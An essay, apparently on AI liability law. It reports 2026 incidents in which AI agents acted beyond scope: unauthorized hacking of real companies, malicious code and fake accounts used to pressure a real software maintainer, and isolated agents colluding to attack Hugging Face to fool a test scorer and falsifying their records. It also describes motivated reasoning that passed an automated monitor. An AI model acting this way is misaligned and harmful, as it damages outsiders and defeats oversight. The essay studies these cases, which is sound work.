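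"Intrusive" here means changing data, trying to bypass a login or scanning for weaknesses. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but proof that access was forbidden made a large difference.

Opus 4.7 knew that the target was real but did not know that it lacked permission. The law can accommodate this because it assesses the mental state for each element of an offence separately. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, gaining unauthorized access is a crime only if the person knows that it is unauthorized, so a human with the same beliefs might have a defence. Whether the model was reckless or negligent about permission depends on which evidence counts. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A person who consciously accepts a one-in-four chance of breaking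 into a stranger's system is reckless. But the original run is better described as negligent, because the model produced that estimate only under questioning, and in reruns its chain of thought mentioned authorization only 1.5% of the time.

The research model's behavior comes closest to an honest but unreasonable mistake. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) deliberating over whether the internet was real, ran experiments, and got the answer wrong. It also stopped by itself when it recognized a real company, which in July gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models respond better. But in reruns from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which undermined that hope.

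A court cannot rerun a human defendant's situation a few hundred times to see how often they would have acted differently. The law judges what the person did on the occasion in question, and on that occasion the research model stopped. The 5.5% figure is more informative for an evaluator, who wants to know what the model will do next time.

### The software maintainer

Mythos 5 had meanwhile been involved in another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment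 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers with its actions. During long tasks, a system periodically replaces the model's earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Some copies of the model then continued the task in a simulation, while others answered questions about the task.

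With about four additions, the copies that answered questions acknowledged more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, the copies that continued the task attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped all but three of the 25 copies.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough. The momentum effect may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result, immediately before the model's next move, whereas AISI put its additions in a long summary that partly contradicted them.

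Of the results on Mythos 5, this one comes closest to showing knowledge, because the model could state that a real person would be harmed in the same circumstances in which it attacked. But the copies that gave these answers were separate from the copies that attacked, so treating them as a single guilty mind is a little like adding together what different employees of a bank knew. In the attacking runs, most models considered real harm in fewer than half of their chains of thought, with the share ranging from 11% to 57% across models.

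Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour motivated reasoning, probably directed at finishing the task. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model that reasoned badly for any cause would mostly have erred in this direction. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made more such arguments than less capable Claude models did. If the cause were simply a lack of ability, the less capable models should have made more.

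Nobody can ethically repeat these experiments on real victims, so the follow-up tests are simulations, and a model that writes "this is simulated" is correct. In AISI's broader test of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But Astra also correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. An attempt to deliver malicious code could therefore come from a readiness to attack real people or from an accurate belief that no real people were involved.

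Low rates of harmful behavior are ambiguous too. Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But these newer models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, so the low rates may mean that they are better behaved or only that they recognized the test more often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A chain of thought is more convincing when it counts against the model, much as lawyers believe a person's admission more readily than an excuse. The clearest admissions of 2026 came from OpenAI's agents.

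In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

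Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. The agents joined because they expected the group's work on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part.

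A human who wrote the same things would have no defence of mistake. The agents directly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the scorer, and they knew this was outside their task. They did not aim to damage Hugging Face.

This is also the incident that looks most like scheming, which researchers define as a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend and hiding that it is doing so. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents whose records the investigators studied showed clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. But the reason the agents gave for tampering was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, so the investigators could read a fairly frank account of the deception, which a careful schemer would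 not have left. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by its own models.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### Scheming or malfunction

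Some researchers think anyone who claims a model schemed should bear the burden of proof. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers on those projects read meaning into selected anecdotes, and better-controlled studies later found that much of the apparent language was imitation. Summerfield and colleagues ask for clear hypotheses and control conditions, and warn against describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without good reason.

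The advice suits a single strange transcript, where a mundane error is usually the likelier explanation. Anthropic's July post shows how the same default can fail. The post freely attributed innocent beliefs to the models, but "Claude believed it was in a simulation" is as much a claim about a mind as "Claude knew it wasn't". The resampling experiments supplied the missing controls, and their results were evidence against the innocent explanation.

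An incident can also involve both a malfunction and misaligned aims. A broken environment started the Claude incidents and impossible tasks set off many of the OpenAI agents, but in both cases the models responded with persistent, flexible efforts to reach a goal. Mythos 5, for example, tried one email provider after another until it found one that PyPI accepted. An ordinary fault, such as a corrupted file, doesn't adapt in that way. These incidents differ from the stronger idea of scheming in the goals the models pursued. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

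Anthropic reports that its researchers, even with full access to the evidence, sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account of itself. When reviewers judge most incidents to be mundane errors, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they can recognize the exceptions. Two reviewers who each labelled 90% of incidents "error" at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

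METR may provide an outside view of the Claude incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published a separate document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that "relatively lightweight" review relied solely on Anthropic's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

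### How Mythos 5 came to reason this way

Even if Mythos 5 was reckless in a functional sense, the people who trained it could still have been careful, careless or worse. Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. One possible contributor is that much of a model's training takes place in mock environments. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or program it was using was fake, which was true. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, noting that this was only a sandbox. But these excuses became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged them consistently.

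A decision by Anthropic's staff is easier to trace. They trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was given tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. Staff left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. In a later experiment, a copy trained with more tasks of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst.

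On this account, Anthropic did not know that Mythos 5 would attack real systems, and a small drop in a noisy test score is weak evidence that anyone consciously disregarded the risk. A plaintiff could more easily argue negligence by pointing to the missing practice tasks or the internet connection that nobody checked. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs of a simulated exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Those rates may overstate the danger, because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour and the models correctly wrote that it was fake. But because Anthropic has published the rates, it will be hard for the company to argue that nobody there was aware of the risk if one of these later models attacks a real company in similar circumstances.

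## Whether liability should depend on intent

A developer that had never measured how often its models misbehave could deny knowing about the risk more easily than Anthropic could. Several legal scholars want liability for AI systems to depend less on what anyone knew or wanted, partly because a guilty state of mind is hard to prove and partly because there may not have been one.

### Risky agents without intentions

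The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make the case most directly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Today's AI systems don't have intentions in the way that people do.
2. Many laws make liability depend on intention, so people might escape those laws by using an AI system where they used to employ a person.
3. The law should therefore apply objective standards, which don't depend on what anybody actually had in mind.

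Under an objective standard, a court can presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, the court can require the people behind the system to meet a standard of conduct, usually reasonable care.

Libel shows why Ayres and Balkin think this is necessary. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator. On their view, the chatbot has no malice for the senator to prove, so the court should treat it as a possibly defective product and ask whether its developers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing.

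They also explain why people deserve more lenient treatment. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness of their threatening effect, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of misjudging what the law allows. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

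### Do AI systems lack intentions?

Gervais and Nay call the first step "metaphysical denial", since they don't think legal intent has to be a mental state. They ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave as though they had intentions. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web service despite missing files, permission errors and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits and costs that their instructions didn't mention.

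The negotiations are better evidence of intent because nobody had told the negotiators to bluff. An agent that keeps trying to build what it was told to build may only be following instructions.

Gervais and Nay list five factors that should make a court more willing to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence, how far its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Only autonomy and persistence have much to do with intention. Opacity, for example, doesn't make a system more purposeful. The other three factors are reasons to hold somebody responsible, which is also what Ayres and Balkin want.

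The disagreement over whether models have intentions like ours matters less than it seems. Even if they did, a court couldn't collect damages from a model, and it would still have to decide which people or companies should pay.

### Would anyone escape?

People who use AI systems to do deliberate harm don't escape liability under existing law, because their own intent counts. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, describes sellers of posters on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and programmed their software to carry out the agreement. The software did nearly all the work, but American prosecutors had no trouble charging the sellers. Ayres and Balkin accept this point, and would find actual malice if somebody wrote a prompt to get defamatory claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims were true.

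People can also be liable for what an AI agent does where the law doesn't require intent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. As Gervais and Nay explain, his liability under contract law would depend on what he had authorized the agent to do, or had led the other side to believe it could do. What the agent "meant" is irrelevant. A person who gives an agent broad discretion normally bears the risk of how the agent uses it.

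Negligence, product liability and disparate impact claims don't require intent. The gap that worries Ayres and Balkin exists only under rules that do, such as those for most serious crimes, punitive damages, intentional discrimination and libel of public figures. The attack on Hugging Face falls into this gap. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes, but Slabe writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that no criminal offence squarely fits the company's conduct. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy doesn't close the gap, because it removes an excuse but still leaves the prosecutor or plaintiff to prove intent.

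### Do objective standards follow?

Ayres and Balkin hold that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with an AI system, but their libel rule imposes a heavier one. A newspaper isn't liable for a reporter's careless mistake about a senator, but under their rule somebody would be liable if the paper's AI system made the same mistake through careless design. A developer might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. That would affect the people who run the chatbot and read its answers, who have the same interest in free discussion that *Counterman* protects.

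Presuming intent is riskier still. A hiring model trained on a biased archive would foreseeably mark older people down. If a court presumed that the model intended this and attributed that intent to the firm, it would treat Dogwood, which never thought of testing, the same as Ash, which chose the archive to keep older people out. A standard of reasonable care is a better substitute because it would hold Dogwood responsible for failing to test.

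### Strict liability for dangerous AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful.

Weil mainly objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so large. An AI developer that ran all the usual tests would probably win too, even if nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe and the reasonable choice was to wait. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, adds that strict liability spares judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes so quickly.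 Porcaro admits that one obstacle is that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, while hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft.

The best objection to strict liability is that it could stop useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the damages, so liability slows development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. This argument works if the developer can charge for most of the benefits. Suppose a system does the public $100 million of good and $40 million of harm, but its developer can earn only $30 million from it. Society would gain $60 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing it. Weil concedes a similar problem with safety research, which companies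 underfund because everyone shares the results.

Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil would therefore award punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cost *H* and there are *N* near misses for each one, each near miss should carry damages of *H*/*N*. A court can't collect more than some maximum *M*, so the method covers only catastrophes for which

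*H* ≤ *N* × *M*

Under Weil's proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages for near misses would depend on the size of the risk, and a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove malice. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, this approach covers harms up to 1,000 times what a company and its insurers can pay, but if there are ten, it covers only ten times that amount. Companies might respond by preventing the small accidents that expose them to damages while leaving the larger danger in place. In a discussion of the proposal, Weil suggests setting the damages according to how closely preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one.

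Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather improve negligence law. Courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles that of a person committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a plaintiff infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. This would help victims who can't identify the developer's mistake, without making every careful developer liable.

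### Treating the model as an employee

Diamantis starts with the large employers of more than a century ago. Their employees hurt people in ways the employers couldn't predict, and usually had too little money to compensate the victims. The law responded with respondeat superior, which makes employers liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work. Diamantis would extend the same logic to software, so that the law treats an AI system's actions as the company's own without having to treat the system as a separate person.

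*Employed Algorithms* (2022) would limit the rule to algorithms that a company "employs", meaning that the company has substantial control over them and benefits substantially from them. The company would be liable for harm by such an algorithm as it would be for harm by a human employee. An employer that licenses a hiring model might benefit greatly from it but have very little control over it, so a court could find that the vendor employs the model.

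Slabe objects that the company's precautions would have no bearing on its guilt. Diamantis could reply that the American federal rule treats companies the same way when human employees break the law, and that this gives companies a reason to supervise them. Slabe's more serious objection is that a model, unlike an employee, may have no state of mind that the law can attribute to the company. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such patterns may be hard to prove.

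Such patterns would be easy to prove for some models, since an expert can run the same model thousands of times. But the five hiring firms' identical models would all show the same pattern, so a court that inferred a guilty mind from it would have to find one at Elm as well as at Ash. In Diamantis's later work, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) concludes that most available ways of holding companies liable for algorithms as they are for employees fail its criteria, and *Reasonable AI* (2025) proposes a negligence standard.

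### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new crime that does not depend on the model's mental state. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover accidents during testing. The company would then be guilty unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions.

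Slabe's offence is modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. It goes further than the British offence, which still requires prosecutors to prove that somebody connected with the organization committed fraud, because it doesn't require any individual to be guilty. Slabe describes it as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

That reversal is also its main weakness. If a jury thought it 45% likely that Elm had taken reasonable precautions, it would have to convict. In an ordinary criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, the same jury would have to acquit. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence, so the company should have to produce it. A company that expects this can keep good records from the start, and it can't go to prison if it loses. The reply is fairly convincing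 for a large developer with a compliance department. It is weaker for a small one, and the British offence applies only to large organizations.

### Charging the company with the model's intent

A court could instead treat the model's state of mind as the company's. If a crime requires intent and the model had it, the company would be guilty, even if no one who worked there intended the crime. One argument for this rule is that American federal law already attributes employees' intent to the company. Another is that it would give developers a strong reason to invest in understanding and monitoring their models.

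The practical objection is that courts would have to determine a model's intent, which Anthropic's researchers found difficult even with full access to the model. Yao calls looking inside neural networks for intent a dead end, because the methods aren't yet reliable enough for a court. Even if the methods improve, the rule could reward concealment. Mythos 5's written explanations made its attacks look innocent to an automated monitor, and a company liable for guilty-looking reasoning would have a reason to train its models to write more such explanations.

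There is also an objection in principle to convicting a company of intentional hacking because of its model's state of mind. Gervais and Nay point out that the law makes owners pay for what dangerous animals do without attributing human intentions to the animals. Convicting the company is closer to convicting a dog's owner of biting somebody. Supporters can reply that a dog can't plan a break-in, and that companies design their models. But then the company's wrongdoing is in the design, which a court can examine directly.

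The proposals differ most in how they would treat the five hiring firms. Weil's rule and Slabe's offence are meant for more dangerous systems, so the comparison assumes that both also cover hiring.

| What liability depends on | Firms liable |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ash |
| Purpose or knowledge | Ash and Birch |
| Lack of reasonable care | Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood |
| Failure to prove reasonable precautions | The same four, and Elm if its records are poor |
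| Harm alone | All five |
| The model's conduct or intent, attributed to the firm | All five or none |

### Reasons to keep intent

The table also suggests that if the law ignored people's states of mind, criminal convictions would be less informative. A conviction signals to the public that the defendant did something wrong, and Diamantis and Slabe both warn that convicting the blameless weakens this message. If Ash and Elm had the same conviction on their records, an applicant who looked them up couldn't tell which firm had set out to exclude older people.

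Punishment should also be proportionate to the wrong. Compensation can reasonably be the same for all five firms, because the rejected applicants lost the same wages. But most people would think Ash deserves a harsher punishment than Dogwood, and under a rule that ignores intent, courts have to punish Ash too little or Dogwood too much.

Deliberate harm needs different deterrence. Suppose a company could earn $5 million by planting a backdoor that does its rivals $4 million of harm, and expects investigators to catch it one time in four. If it only has to pay compensation, its expected cost is $1 million, which leaves an expected profit of $4 million. The penalty must exceed $20 million to make the sabotage unprofitable. Disguising the sabotage as a mistake makes detection less likely, which raises the penalty needed.

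If courts imposed the same $20 million for every accidental flaw that did $4 million of harm, companies would withdraw many products that do more good than harm. People want no sabotage at all, but they accept some accidents in order to have useful technology. The difference isn't absolute, because careless companies may also escape detection, but they don't usually set out to evade investigators.

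These arguments support requiring intent for punishment but not for compensation, since an injured person needs the money whatever the company intended. Krook, in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), proposes a similar division within criminal law. People who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards would commit an offence of intent, while well-known risks would carry strict liability. Gervais and Nay would keep criminal law as a last resort, aimed at people who recklessly deploy a system, and suggest new offences for creating unjustifiable risks even when no harm follows.

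### When ignorance is cheaper

Making punishment depend on knowledge has a serious drawback: it can reward companies for not finding out about flaws. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous flaw. If left alone, the flaw will cause harm, and the developer must pay $50 million in compensation whether or not it knew about the flaw. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $10 million repair would then halve the chance of harm. The developer will release the model in any case.

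If it doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. If it tests, it pays for the test, and in the 20% of cases with a flaw it also pays for the repair and has a 50% chance of paying compensation. Its expected cost is then $8 million, so it tests.

Now suppose that juries add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the developer knew about the flaw. A harm that cost $50 million now costs $150 million, but only if the developer ran the test. (All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

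| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 0.5 × 50) = 8 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Punitive damages for known flaws | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 0.5 × 150) = 18 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Punitive damages for known flaws and unreasonable failure to test | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 0.5 × 150) = 18 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 |

Under the second rule, the developer saves $8 million by staying ignorant, and the public faces twice the chance of harm. The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't solve the problem, because a 20% chance is too low for it to apply. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could infer awareness from a failure to test in high-risk settings. But that stretches the meaning of awareness, and a court would do better to punish the failure as unreasonable.

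The third rule punishes an unreasonable failure to test, so testing is again the cheaper choice for the developer. Juries don't have to apply the rule every time. The developer will run the test as long as it expects them to punish such a failure more than 40% of the time.

A court can use the same figures to decide whether failing to test was unreasonable. Finding the flaw lets the developer spend $10 million to avoid $25 million of expected harm, a gain of $15 million. The chance that the flaw exists is one in five, so the test is worth $3 million on average, more than the $1 million it costs. If it cost $4 million, skipping it would be reasonable.

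In some cases, the developer in the example would still run the test under the second rule. It might cancel the release if it found the flaw, and the test would be worth running if cancelling cost less than $45 million. Juries may also be lenient with a company that tried to repair the flaw. The developer would still test if it expected them to punish it less than one time in five after a repair.

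Another solution is to exempt companies from punitive damages if they test and make a reasonable repair. This brings the expected cost of testing back down to $8 million without punishing mere carelessness as severely as conscious disregard. Weil's strict liability for compensation has the same advantage in this example, because what the developer owes doesn't depend on what it knew.

Texas protects companies that discover violations through their own testing for a similar reason, and legal privilege has a similar effect when it keeps a company's test results secret. But privilege protects a company whether or not it fixes what it finds, and it keeps the results from the people the flaw has hurt. An exemption should apply only if the company fixes the flaw. Otherwise Birch, which found the age penalty in its own test and released the model unchanged, could claim it too.
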